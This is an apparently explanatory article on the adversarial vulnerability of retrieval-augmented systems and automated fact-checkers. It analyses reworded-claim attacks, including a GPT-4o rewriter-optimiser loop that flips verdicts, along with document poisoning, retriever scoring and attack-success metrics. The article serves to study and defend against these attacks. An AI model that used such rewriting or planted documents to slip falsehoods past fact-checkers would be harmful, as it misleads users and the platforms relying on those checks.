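# How the design of retrieval-augmented systems affects their vulnerability to adversarial inputs

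## How a retrieval-augmented system works and where it can be attacked

A retrieval-augmented system looks up documents for each input and uses a language model to answer from them. A language model's own knowledge is stored in its parameters, the numerical weights set during training. That knowledge stops at the date of the training data and is hard to inspect or correct. With a document collection outside the model, an operator can add or replace pages without retraining the model, and a user can check an answer against the page it came from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its usual name, often shortened to RAG. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists Bing Search, Perplexity AI and Google Search with AI Overviews among the products that use it.

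A retrieval-augmented system has three parts: a corpus of documents, a retriever, and a generator. The retriever ranks the documents for a query and returns the top few, and the generator, a language model, reads them and writes the answer. Because the answer depends on the query and the documents as well as the model, an attacker can try to cause a wrong answer by manipulating either the query or the documents, without changing the model.

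Automated fact-checkers that look up evidence are also retrieval-augmented systems. Such a system takes a short claim, compares it with documents and returns a verdict, usually true or false. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany and Chiang, 2025) describes its parts as a retrieval mechanism, an evidence database and an evidence comparison mechanism, which correspond to the retriever, corpus and generator. Lewis and colleagues applied the model they had built for question answering to FEVER, a benchmark in which a system must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or lacks enough information to do either. They changed only the output, which became a single token representing the label. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) adds a first stage that picks out claims worth checking and a last stage that writes a justification for the verdict.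 The attacks relevant here target the two stages in between, evidence retrieval and verdict prediction.

### One claim through the pipeline

Suppose someone submits the claim "Zinc cures colds" to a fact-checker that searches a collection of health articles.

The system first turns the claim into a query. In the simplest design, the query is the claim verbatim. Other designs expand the claim with related terms or split it into sub-questions, and Sharma (2025) catalogues many of these in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In all of them, the query depends on how the claim is worded, so the person who writes the claim has some influence over what the system retrieves.

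The retriever then gives every document a score for that query and keeps the $k$ documents with the highest scores. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the step as

$$R(q,\mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q),E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

where $q$ is the query, $\mathcal{D}$ the corpus of $N$ documents, $E$ an encoder that turns text into a vector and $\sigma$ a measure of similarity. (Their notation fits dense retrieval. For lexical retrieval one puts a word-matching score in place of $\sigma$.) The cut at $k$ is severe. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and passed on 5 or 10 of them during training. A chunk in eleventh place might as well not exist. What counts is therefore a document's rank and not its score as such, and an attacker can change the outcome either by pushing the true evidence below the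 cut or by getting something else above it.

Next the generator receives the claim, the $k$ documents and an instruction on what to do with them. Most systems put all of this into one prompt. Lewis and colleagues did it differently, and their version shows how a retrieval score can carry over into the answer:

$$p(y\mid x) \approx \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\; p(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $z$ a retrieved document. The generator computes the probability of each output given each document separately, and the system averages these probabilities, giving more weight to documents the retriever ranked higher.

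In the last step, the generator gives a verdict on the claim. If the retriever has found an article reporting that zinc does not cure colds, a competent generator should return "false". If it has found only articles about cold weather, the generator has to rely on what it learned in training or on cues in the claim's phrasing, which often works better than one would expect. In the experiments of *FaVIQ* (2021), a fact-verification dataset, a BART model given only the claim correctly labelled 79% of FEVER claims as supported or refuted. The same model with retrieved passages reached 87%. The verdict can therefore still be right when an attack cuts off the evidence, so a right verdict does not prove that the system found the evidence.

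*FaVIQ* also shows that the retriever and the verdict model can be chosen separately. Its experiments used BART as the verdict model and gave it passages from a word-matching retriever in one variant and from a retriever that compares learned vectors in another.

### How a retriever scores a document

Lexical retrieval ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Its standard formula is BM25, which dates from the 1990s and needs no training. Many variants are in circulation. The one below is the form in the Lucene search library, as Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, sets it out:

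$$B(Q,D) = \sum_{i=1}^{|Q|} \mathrm{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{TF}(q_i,D)}{\mathrm{TF}(q_i,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L_{avg}}\right)}$$

$$\mathrm{IDF}(q_i) = \ln\left(\frac{N-\mathrm{DF}(q_i)+0.5}{\mathrm{DF}(q_i)+0.5}+1\right)$$

The sum runs over the words $q_i$ of the query $Q$. Term frequency, $\mathrm{TF}(q_i,D)$, is the number of times the word occurs in document $D$. It appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the fraction approaches 1 as the word recurs, and each repetition adds less than the one before. Inverse document frequency, IDF, gives rare words more weight. It is calculated from $\mathrm{DF}(q_i)$, the number of documents that contain the word, and $N$, the total number of documents. The ratio $|D|/L_{avg}$ normalises for length by comparing the document's length with the average, which stops long documents from scoring well merely because they contain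 a lot of words. The constant $k_1$ sets how quickly the gain from repetition shrinks, and $b$ sets how strongly length counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). TF-IDF, the older scheme, also multiplies a frequency by a rarity weight, but in its traditional form it does not limit how much repetition can raise the score.

This invented example applies the formula to a corpus of 1,000 articles, with $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$. The articles average 8 words, which is unrealistically short but keeps the arithmetic simple. The query is "zinc cures colds", which a stemmer, a routine that strips word endings, reduces to *zinc*, *cure* and *cold*. If 10 articles contain *zinc*, 50 contain *cure* and 200 contain *cold*, the IDF weights are 4.56, 2.99 and 1.61.

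Document A reads "Zinc lozenges do not cure the common cold". It has 8 words, which is the average, so its length term is 1. Each of the three query words occurs once, so the fraction for each is $1/(1+1.2) = 0.455$. Document B reads "Cold air, cold water and cold hands: what winter swimmers should expect in January and February". It has 16 words and contains *cold* three times but neither of the other query words. Its length term is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 2 = 1.75$, so the fraction for *cold* is $3/(3+1.2\times1.75) = 0.588$.

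| Query word | IDF | Contribution in A | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| zinc | 4.56 | 2.07 | 0 |
| cure | 2.99 | 1.36 | 0 |
| cold | 1.61 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Total | | 4.16 | 0.95 |

Document A scores much higher than B, and half of its score comes from the rare word *zinc*. Repeating *cold* cannot lift B above A, because that word can never contribute more than its IDF of 1.61. BM25 measures only how well a document's words match the query's, so the scores don't reflect that *cold* is a temperature in B and an illness in the query, or that A refutes the claim. The generator has to determine whether a document supports or contradicts the claim. A query word that is missing from a document adds zero, even if the document contains a perfect synonym.

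The choice between BM25 variants hardly matters on average. Lù compared five of them on BEIR, a collection of retrieval benchmarks, with the constants held fixed, and their average scores for ranking quality ranged from 39.5 to 39.9 out of 100. The constants can matter much more. On FEVER, the fact-checking corpus in BEIR, the Lucene variant scored 50.3 with the constants from the example above and 63.8 with $k_1 = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$. Two studies that both claim to have attacked "a BM25 retriever" may therefore have attacked retrievers that perform quite differently.

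Dense retrieval drops the words and compares vectors. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built the retriever, DPR for short, that Lewis and colleagues then used. One neural network, $E_Q$, turns the question into a list of 768 numbers. A second, $E_P$, does the same for every passage in advance. The score is the dot product of the two lists, that is, the sum of the products of their matching entries:

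$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

Other systems use the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The two measures are equal when every vector has length 1 but can differ otherwise. For a query vector (0.6, 0.8) and a passage vector (0.8, 0.6), both are 0.96. Doubling the passage vector to (1.6, 1.2) doubles the dot product to 1.92 but doesn't change the cosine.

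The networks' training determines which texts they place near each other. Karpukhin and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of questions and passages, adjusting the weights so that the right passage for a question scored above a set of wrong ones. They give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage that calls Sauron "the villain". A word-matching system would have difficulty connecting the two, but a dense retriever can place "bad guy" close to "villain". In their tests, DPR found a passage with the answer among its first 20 for 78.4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On another dataset, SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% to DPR's 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues say this is partly because annotators wrote each SQuAD question with the passage in front of them and so reused its words.

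Hybrid retrieval adds the two kinds of score. Karpukhin and colleagues took the top 2,000 passages from each retriever, pooled them and ranked the pool by $\mathrm{BM25}(q,p) + \lambda\cdot\mathrm{sim}(q,p)$, with $\lambda = 1.1$.

### Two channels of attack

An outside attacker can reach this pipeline through the input or the corpus, and the two channels differ in what the attacker has to control.

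A reworded-input attack requires control of only the input. The attacker rewrites a claim so that a human reader would still take it to mean the same thing, then submits the new version. Bethany and Chiang define a strict form of this attack, in which the attacker cannot see inside the system and receives only a true-or-false verdict, with no confidence score to show whether a rewrite came close. The attacker also gets few tries, because commercial services limit queries and charge for them. The attacker wants $f(\tilde{x}) \neq y^*$, where $f$ is the fact-checker, $\tilde{x}$ is the rewritten claim and $y^*$ is the correct label. The rewritten claim must also keep the original meaning and read as normal prose. A rewrite can succeed by making the retriever miss the evidence, so that it never reaches the generator, or by making the generator misjudge how the claim relates to evidence that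 was retrieved.

A planted-document attack requires write access to something the system searches, but does not change the user's question. Zou and colleagues list some easy ways to get that access. If the corpus comes from Wikipedia, the attacker can edit Wikipedia, and they cite an estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of its documents. If it comes from the open web, the attacker can publish a web page. For a private company collection, the attacker needs an insider. Their attacker cannot read the corpus or query the generator, and may or may not know which retriever the system uses. To work, a planted document must meet what Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. It must rank among the top $k$ for the target question, and it must then lead the generator to give the attacker's chosen answer. The scoring formulas above determine only whether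 it meets the retrieval condition.

The difference in access affects who is harmed. Someone who rewords a claim affects only the verdict on that submission, which may be enough if they want to get a false post past a content filter. A document planted in the corpus can mislead anyone who later asks the question it targets, but the attacker has to guess how those people will phrase the question.

The corpus can be static, meaning a fixed collection that the operator controls, or it can be the live web. This choice matters mostly for the second channel, since a closed archive is harder to write to than the internet. It is independent of whether the ranking is lexical or dense, although people often confuse "static" with "lexical".

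Some attacks fit neither channel. Tran and colleagues describe backdoors that an attacker trains into the retriever or the generator, and attacks that extract private documents without trying to change the answer. Liu and colleagues group planting evidence with altering genuine evidence, for instance by deleting the sentence that answers the question. Both require write access, but altering evidence requires access to particular existing documents, which is much more than the ability to add a new one.

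### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs for which the system gives the wrong result the attacker wanted. Zou and colleagues compute it over all target questions and count an answer only if it is the one the attacker picked. If the question is who runs OpenAI and the attacker's answer is Tim Cook, then "Elon Musk" is an error but not a success. A true-or-false verdict can be wrong in only one way, so every error on an attacked claim counts as a success, including errors the system would have made without the attack. Bethany and Chiang's condition $f(\tilde{x}) \neq y^*$, taken by itself, also counts those errors. Some studies therefore compute ASR only over inputs that the system handled correctly before the attack, which may be called clean-conditioned ASR.

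An example with invented counts shows how much the denominator matters. A tester submits 200 false claims to two fact-checkers. Before any attack, the first gets 120 right and the second 180, for baseline accuracies of 60% and 90%. A rewording attack then overturns 54 of the first system's correct verdicts and 72 of the second's. Claims that a system already had wrong stay wrong. The tester also discards rewordings that change a claim's meaning, which leaves usable ones for 90 of the 120 claims the first system got right and 150 of the 180 the second got right.

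| What the tester divides | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts after the attack, by all claims | 134/200 = 67% | 92/200 = 46% |
| Overturned verdicts, by all claims | 54/200 = 27% | 72/200 = 36% |
| Overturned verdicts, by claims right beforehand (clean-conditioned ASR) | 54/120 = 45% | 72/180 = 40% |
| Overturned verdicts, by claims right beforehand with a usable rewriting | 54/90 = 60% | 72/150 = 48% |

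The attack success rate (ASR) for the first system ranges from 27% to 67%, depending on the denominator. The second row reverses the order of the two systems, making the more accurate one look more fragile simply because it had more correct verdicts to lose. For an operator, the first row measures how many false claims will get through under attack. The third row is the fairest measure of what the attack itself adds. An ASR reported without its denominator is not enough to determine either.

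Recall@$k$ measures the retriever alone. It is the share of the needed evidence that appears among the top $k$ documents. If a claim takes two articles to refute and the retriever returns one of them, recall for that claim is 50%. Karpukhin and colleagues instead report top-$k$ retrieval accuracy, which is the share of questions for which at least one of the $k$ passages contains the answer. Recall helps to locate a failure. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversational rewordings of FEVER claims lowered one retriever's recall from 90% to 72.2%. This shows that the rewordings harmed retrieval, but not how many verdicts were wrong as a result.

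### Three design factors

Three properties of a system are usually proposed to explain why attacks succeed more often on some designs than on others. The first is the type of retriever, which can be lexical, dense or hybrid. The second is coupling, meaning how far the reasoning model controls what the system retrieves and whether it can search again after reading. Tran and colleagues treat it as an open question whether newer designs, including those in which the model runs its own searches, reduce attacks or merely shift them. The third is baseline accuracy, which designers cannot set directly because it results from the retriever, the coupling, the generator and the corpus together. A comparison between two finished products will therefore usually vary all three properties at once.

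## Four fact-checkers under the same rewording attack

CAMOUFLAGE, by Bethany and colleagues, is useful for comparing designs because it tested four fact-checkers against the same attack, with the same claims, the same query limit and the same test of whether a rewrite kept its meaning. The attack overturned 97% of ClaimBuster's correct verdicts and 20% of those from Perplexity's Sonar. ClaimBuster looks claims up in a stored collection of earlier fact-checks, while the other three systems search the web and have a language model weigh the results. Other differences between the systems, and the way Bethany and colleagues scored them, could also explain the gap, so the study does not by itself establish that static lexical retrieval is the weak design.

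### The claims and the attack

The claims come from LIAR-New, a set of 1,957 political statements that the US fact-checking site PolitiFact has rated. Bethany and colleagues merged PolitiFact's six grades into two, which gives 1,663 false statements and 294 true ones. They left out statements that lacked the context needed to check them, such as a remark by an unnamed senator, and drew 500 claims at random.

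Two instances of the language model GPT-4o ran the attack, one as a rewriter and one as an optimiser. The rewriter reworded the claim. If the new version failed, the optimiser used the conditions it had missed to revise the rewriter's instructions. The fact-checker returned only true or false. The attack stopped at the first acceptable rewrite that drew a wrong verdict, or after ten queries. In the full version, the optimiser had a record of every earlier attempt. Bethany and colleagues also ran a version in which it had only the latest attempt, and one with no optimiser, where the rewriter tried again with unchanged instructions.

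A rewrite counted only if it passed four automatic checks. MPNet, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, had to place the rewrite close to the original (a cosine similarity of at least 0.61). BERTScore, which pairs up the words of two texts and compares their vectors, had to reach 0.77. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, then had to confirm that the core assertion was unchanged and that the text was coherent English. Three graduate students judged 200 pairs of claims and rewrites, and Bethany and colleagues set the two thresholds to exclude every rewrite the students had rejected. As a result, the checks also excluded many rewrites the students found acceptable.

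This filter is strict, though probably a little less strict than it looks. The zero error rate was measured on the same 200 pairs used to set the thresholds, so the rate could be higher on new rewrites. The successful rewrites also used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the originals did. "Zinc might cure some colds" (an invented example) is a weaker claim than "Zinc cures colds", and a fact-checker that accepts it has not clearly made a mistake. The students' guidelines asked whether the fundamental idea survived, regardless of wording, style or level of detail, so a hedged version could pass. Bethany and colleagues don't report how many rewrites were hedged. Some of their successes may have changed the claim, most likely against the systems whose language model takes such words into account.

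### What the four systems do

ClaimBuster, one of the earliest automated fact-checkers, comes from a research group at the University of Texas at Arlington. Bethany and colleagues queried only one part of it, an interface named fact_matcher. A claim matcher takes a new claim and ranks previously rated claims by their similarity to it, without weighing evidence. The survey *Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) treats this task as separate from validating a claim. If a stored claim is similar enough, its old rating can serve as the verdict.

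The developers' 2017 paper, *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (Hassan, Arslan and colleagues), describes a matcher with two measures of similarity, one that compares tokens (roughly, words) and one that compares meaning. Their 2019 paper, *ClaimPortal* (Majithia, Arslan and colleagues), mentions only the token comparison. It describes a repository of fact-checks from PolitiFact, Snopes, FactCheck.org, the Washington Post and others, searched by an Elasticsearch server. Elasticsearch runs on the Lucene library, whose BM25 formula appears above, though the paper does not name the formula used. As of 2019, then, the matcher was a lexical retriever over a curated collection.

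What the matcher ran on in 2025 is less certain. ClaimBuster's undated fact-checking page lists results from the Google Fact-Check API alongside results from knowledge bases and Google Search. Google Fact Check is essentially a search engine over published fact-checks, and *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) warns that it may return a claim that is only related to the input. If the matcher now relies on that service, it still depends on finding an earlier fact-check of the same claim, but Google does the ranking, and nobody outside Google can say with confidence that the ranking is lexical.

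Verifact follows a design by Tian and colleagues in which two language-model agents retrieve evidence from the web and reason from it. Bethany and colleagues gave it the Google Search API and GPT-4o-mini. They call a system by Singhal and colleagues "ICL", after in-context learning, the practice of putting a few worked examples into the model's prompt. The original ICL searched a local knowledge base by vector similarity. Bethany and colleagues replaced that with Google Search, used the open model Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct for the verdict and reduced its answers to true or false. The new search method matters for the question of retriever type because it left none of the four targets with a dense retriever over a static corpus.

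Perplexity's Sonar is a commercial service that combines live web search with a language model. Bethany and colleagues used it as the company's fastest and cheapest option, comparable to GPT-4o-mini on standard text benchmarks. Perplexity does not publish how it forms queries, ranks pages or chooses the text it gives the model.

### How often the attack worked

Every rate below is a clean-conditioned ASR. For comparison, Bethany and colleagues ran four older attacks that change single words or characters, for instance by swapping in a synonym or misspelling. The last column gives the highest rate any of the four reached on each system.

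| System | What it searches | Full attack | Without the optimiser | Best word- or character-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster | Existing fact-checks | 97.0% | 95.0% | 26.6% (CLARE) |
| Verifact | Google Search | 40.3% | 35.9% | 2.2% (TextFooler) |
| ICL | Google Search | 30.4% | 20.1% | 3.9% (CLARE) |
| Perplexity Sonar | Live web | 20.0% | 14.6% | 1.2% (TextFooler) |

The headline average for the full attack is 46.9%, but ClaimBuster accounts for much of it. The other three average 30.2%.

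The comparison with the older attacks overstates CAMOUFLAGE's advantage. Those attacks need probability scores to decide which word to change, and the four target systems don't provide any. Bethany and colleagues therefore trained a stand-in classifier, developed the changes against it and then tried them on the real systems, which they concede is not an entirely fair comparison. The older attacks are more useful for comparing the targets, because they had the same ten-query limit on every system. All four older attacks overturned at least 10% of ClaimBuster's correct verdicts, and none reached 4% on any other system.

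The older attacks also help show whether chance could explain Perplexity's 20% rate. A system that searches the live web and samples its answer from a language model may give different verdicts on identical input. If Perplexity gave a wrong verdict at random on 2% of queries, ten tries would produce at least one wrong verdict for 18% of claims, even if the rewording had no effect. But among the older attacks, TextFooler overturned only 1.2% of Perplexity's correct verdicts and TextBugger overturned none. Random errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 20%, unless the older attacks used far fewer queries than their limit allowed.

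A higher query limit would probably raise the success rates, as Bethany and colleagues also expect, because they were still rising at the tenth query.

### Why ClaimBuster did worst

Bethany and colleagues offer two reasons for ClaimBuster's results. ClaimBuster is an early system that relies more on traditional language processing, whereas the newer systems have language models that can recognise a reworded claim. It also often answered "not_enough_info" to rewritten claims, which they counted as wrong because they considered the claims checkable. They do not single out lexical ranking as the cause.

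Other details in their results do fit a system that depends on shared words. The optimiser made almost no difference against ClaimBuster. The rewriter reached 95.0% with unchanged instructions, and the version in which the optimiser was given only the latest attempt did slightly worse, at 93.1%. Against ICL, the full optimiser added ten points. So the attack did not need to be tailored to ClaimBuster, and a few ordinary rewordings were usually enough. The successful rewrites also changed the text less than those for the other three systems, averaging about 70 character edits from the original, compared with 83 to 86.

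Ordinary speakers also reword claims in ways that make them hard to match, without intending an attack. *That is a Known Lie* (2020) examined 100 pairs, each consisting of a politician's statement and a PolitiFact article that had already rated the same claim. In 48 of them, approximate string matching could not easily connect the politician's words to the stored claim.

The choice of dataset probably made the fall steeper. LIAR-New takes its statements from PolitiFact, which was also a source for ClaimBuster's repository, so many test claims may have had a near-verbatim match there before the attack. A matcher is most likely to get those claims right, and the ASR counts only claims the system got right before the attack. Rewording then removes the close match that made them easy. This is an inference from the two sources, since Bethany and colleagues do not report which stored claims the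 matcher returned, but it would explain why a system with 61% accuracy lost nearly all of its correct verdicts.

It also shows why the corpus may matter as much as the ranking. A repository of fact-checks may hold only one article on a given claim, so if the rewording makes the search miss it, no other article can replace it. The web may hold dozens of differently worded pages on the subject, and a search that misses one can find another. The study varied the ranking and the corpus together, so it does not separate their effects. A dense retriever over ClaimBuster's repository might have coped better with the rewrites, and so might a lexical retriever over a much larger and more repetitive corpus.

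The scoring also penalized ClaimBuster more heavily. Suppose two hypothetical systems have each judged 100 claims correctly, 85 false and 15 true, as in LIAR-New, and rewording then makes both lose all their evidence. The first system answers "not enough information" every time, so its ASR is 100%. The second has to choose between true and false. It defaults to "false" and is still right 85 times, so its ASR is only 15%, even though the retrieval failure is identical. Bethany and colleagues note that the systems they tested tend to predict "false". Losing an article could therefore leave the verdict unchanged in Verifact, ICL or Perplexity, when it would count as a successful attack on ClaimBuster.

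Whether an abstention should count as a successful attack depends on what the operator does with it. If a platform removes only posts that the checker calls false, a false claim that draws "not enough information" stays up, and the attack has succeeded. If abstentions go to a human reviewer, the attack delays the decision. Bethany and colleagues do not separate abstentions from claims that ClaimBuster labelled wrongly, so the 97% cannot be read as the rate at which ClaimBuster endorsed falsehoods.

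The rate also doesn't cover all of ClaimBuster. Hassan and colleagues describe a separate component, the claim checker, which takes over when the matcher finds nothing. It queries knowledge bases and Google, downloads the top results and picks out sentences that match the claim. Bethany and colleagues called only the matcher, so their test left out the part of ClaimBuster most like the other three targets.

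### Differences among the web-searching systems

Verifact and ICL make a closer comparison because both used Google Search. Verifact's agents take part in the retrieval, which nominally makes it the more tightly coupled system, but the attack overturned 40.3% of its correct verdicts, compared with 30.4% of ICL's. Those rates are based on roughly 412 and 356 claims, so the ten-point gap is about three standard errors if we treat the two sets as independent samples, and it is unlikely to be due to chance.

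However, Verifact and ICL differ in more than coupling. Verifact's verdicts came from GPT-4o-mini, and ICL's came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with worked examples in its prompt. GPT-4o-mini is closely related to the attacker's model, which may or may not have helped the attacker. The two systems were also tested on different claims, because each was attacked only on claims it had judged correctly. ICL had been right less often, so its remaining claims may have been easier to judge, making its verdicts harder to overturn.

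The order also depends on the attack. All four word- and character-level attacks did slightly better against ICL than against Verifact, but the numbers are very small. The best of these attacks overturned about 14 verdicts on ICL and 9 on Verifact. The safest conclusion is that, in this instance, giving agents a part in the search did not protect a system against rewording better than a simpler design with the same search engine.

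It is even harder to draw conclusions about design from Perplexity's lower rate, which is half Verifact's even though both have web search and models of similar benchmark strength. The cause could be a better index, a query step that strips out odd phrasing, more pages per claim or a more cautious prompt. The result only describes one product in early 2025, because we can't attribute it to any design choice without access to the internals.

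Bethany and colleagues do not report recall or any other measure of retrieval for any of the four fact-checkers, and the verdicts alone do not show whether a rewrite kept the retriever from finding the right article or made a model misread it. The type of retriever directly affects whether the right article is found but hardly affects whether a model misreads it.

### Simplifying the claim before checking it

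Bethany and colleagues compared the successful rewrites with the original claims. The originals averaged 103 characters and the rewrites between 132 and 159, depending on the target. Scores on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher means easier, fell from 64 to between 40 and 43, roughly from eighth-grade to college level. They suggest that evidence-based fact-checkers handle complex sentences poorly. However, the comparison leaves out the rewrites that failed. A language model told to rephrase a short political statement may well make it longer and stiffer every time, in which case complexity would not explain why only some of the rewrites worked.

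Their defence partly tests the idea. GPT-4o restates each claim in plain language before it reaches the fact-checker, keeping the facts and removing vague qualifiers. They applied this to the rewrites that had already succeeded in the full attack.

| System | ASR before | ASR with simplification | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster | 97.0% | 58.3% | 40% |
| Verifact | 40.3% | 20.8% | 49% |
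| ICL | 30.4% | 10.6% | 65% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 20.0% | 10.4% | 48% |

Simplification helped every system but helped ClaimBuster least, as one would expect from a system that matches words. The simplified claim is easier to read, but it is a third wording and may not restore the words of the stored fact-check. Reading ease rose by 12 to 14 points on each system, about half of what the attack had removed, so a weaker simplification does not explain ClaimBuster's smaller improvement.

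The reductions are probably larger than an operator would get. Bethany and colleagues did not resubmit the same rewrites without simplification, so some verdicts may have been recovered only because the systems' outputs vary between runs. They also did not simplify the failed rewrites, some of which might succeed in their new wording, or the original claims, where simplification could introduce errors. CAMOUFLAGE uses failed attempts to improve its rewrites, but in this test it could not adapt them to the defended systems.

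## Reworded claims: why word matching loses the evidence

The CAMOUFLAGE comparison changed the corpus along with the ranking, so it could not isolate the effect of word matching. In other studies that ran lexical and dense retrievers over the same documents with the same reworded claims, the lexical retriever usually lost more evidence. In a large test with persuasive rewrites, it lost 2.2 times as much as the dense one on one dataset and 1.3 times as much on another. The difference shrinks, and sometimes reverses, when a rewrite removes the details that identify the subject, when the attacker can choose among many rewrites, or when the rewrite is an ordinary paraphrase.

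### How a rewrite lowers a lexical score

BM25 gives rare words the most weight, so replacing a few of them with synonyms can greatly weaken a claim's match with its evidence, even when the claim's meaning stays the same. Researchers call this problem vocabulary mismatch, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with a query for "car" that misses a document about an "automobile". Names are especially vulnerable because they are often the rarest words in a claim. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes one attack that replaces names with generic terms, so that "Harvard University" becomes "university", and another that substitutes uncommon aliases. Words added in the rewrite also raise the scores of unrelated documents that contain them.

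The invented corpus of 1,000 health articles from the earlier BM25 example shows these effects together. Someone rewrites "Zinc cures colds" as "Zn tablets put an end to a winter cold". The system drops function words such as "to" and reduces the rest to *zn*, *tablet*, *put*, *end*, *winter* and *cold*. Suppose 2 articles contain *zn*, 40 contain *tablet* and 100 contain *winter*, which gives IDF weights of 5.99, 3.21 and 2.30. The weight of *cold* is still 1.61. Articles A and B are from the earlier example, and C and D are new. C and D each have 8 words, the average length, so a matching word contributes 0.455 times its IDF, as it does in A.

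| Article | Score for the original claim | Words shared with the rewrite | Score for the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Zinc lozenges do not cure the common cold" | 4.16 | cold | 0.73 |
| B: the article for winter swimmers | 0.95 | cold, winter | 1.69 |
| C: "Iron tablets are best taken with orange juice" | 0 | tablet | 1.46 |
| D: "Measuring Zn and Cu levels in garden soil" | 0 | zn | 2.72 |

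A falls from first place to fourth, so it never reaches the generator if the system passes on only three articles. It lost 3.43 points when *zinc* and *cure* disappeared from the query, while the new words raised C and D from zero to scores above A's. The soil article now comes first because BM25 gives more weight to rarer words, and *zn* is even rarer in this corpus than *zinc*. An operator could add a rule that treats "Zn" as "zinc", but would need such a rule for every alias and synonym an attacker might use.

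### Why a vector model may still find the article

A dense retriever compares vectors, so it can match a claim to an article that shares no words with it. If its training texts used "Zn" in similar contexts to "zinc", and "put an end to" in similar contexts to "cure", the rewritten claim's vector will probably be close to the original's. Article A, which is about a mineral remedy for colds, may still score higher than articles about soil or swimming.

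This depends on what the network learned. It learns little about an alias that rarely occurs in its training data, and a single vector for a whole text can fail to distinguish two similar names. Dense retrievers also differ from each other much more than BM25 variants do, as the tests on edited social media posts below show.

Learned sparse retrieval lies between the two approaches. Its best-known model, SPLADE, uses a language model to give each text a weight for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, including words the text does not contain. A query containing "Zn" could therefore receive some weight for "zinc" and match article A after all. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (Prajapati, Atilla and Sac, 2026) tested a version with a vocabulary of 30,522 words and word fragments. Most of the weights are zero, so the system can still use a fast word index.

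### Persuasive rewrites of Wikipedia claims

*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) compares BM25 with Contriever, an openly available dense retriever, on claims rewritten with propaganda techniques. The researchers took 6,666 true or false claims from FEVER and 7,389 from FEVEROUS, a related dataset with longer claims and some evidence in tables and lists. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrote every claim with each of 23 techniques, such as slogans, appeals to authority and deliberately vague wording. The researchers kept the 15 techniques whose rewrites left the correct verdict unchanged in more than 80% of a checked sample. The retrievers searched Wikipedia for whole pages, using the claim itself as the query.

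A "blind" attacker in this study picks a technique at random, so its result is the average over all the rewrites. The table shows the losses from the blind attack and from six of the techniques, in percentage points of Recall@5, the share of the needed evidence that appears in the first five pages.

| Technique | Change in length (tokens) | FEVER: BM25 | FEVER: Contriever | FEVEROUS: BM25 | FEVEROUS: Contriever |
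|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 (blind attacker) | +1.4 | 17.4 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 12.1 |
| Obfuscation (vague wording) | −0.4 | 52.8 | 42.0 | 55.5 | 45.1 |
| Slogan | −9.0 | 29.4 | 22.6 | 28.8 | 31.9 |
| Appeal to values | +1.0 | 27.1 | 11.6 | 31.4 | 22.5 |
| Red herring | +10.4 | 14.2 | 2.7 | 8.5 | 2.6 |
| Appeal to hypocrisy | +5.5 | 12.2 | 1.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Repetition | +4.6 | 8.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

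BM25 lost more than Contriever in 28 of the 30 pairings of a technique with a dataset, all except slogans and name-calling on FEVEROUS. For comparison, random typing errors cut BM25's score by 10.6 points on FEVER and 2.4 on FEVEROUS. The difference is probably due in part to FEVEROUS's longer claims, since a 25-token claim can lose a couple of words to typos and still match on the rest.

Contriever's advantage over BM25 is greatest against rewrites that mainly add material. A red herring, for example, introduces an unrelated topic and lengthens the claim by about ten tokens. On FEVER, BM25 lost 14.2 points to this technique and Contriever only 2.7. This fits the zinc example, in which added words make unrelated documents rank higher under BM25 but may only slightly shift a vector for the whole claim. Obfuscation and slogans remove concrete terms, and these two techniques account for more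 than half of Contriever's total loss on FEVER. Against the other 13 techniques, BM25 lost an average of 13.7 points on FEVER and Contriever 4.2.

### When the attacker can choose the rewrite

Leite and colleagues also tested an "oracle" attacker, which tries all the rewrites of a claim and uses the most damaging one. Against this attacker, Recall@5 fell to 9% or less for both retrievers on both datasets. The paper defines the oracle by its access to the verdict model's output, but recall this low suggests that in the retrieval test it picked the rewrite that lowered recall most.

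An attacker who can choose among many rewrites removes most of the dense retriever's advantage. Suppose each rewrite has a 20% chance of hiding the evidence from BM25 and a 10% chance of hiding it from Contriever, and that the attempts are independent. With 15 rewrites, an attacker finds at least one that works against BM25 for 96% of claims, and against Contriever for 79%. Real attempts are not independent, and obfuscation alone accounts for much of the attacks' success, but the effect is the same. The attacker needs some feedback to choose well, and a fact-checker that displays its sources provides it.

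### What vague wording removes

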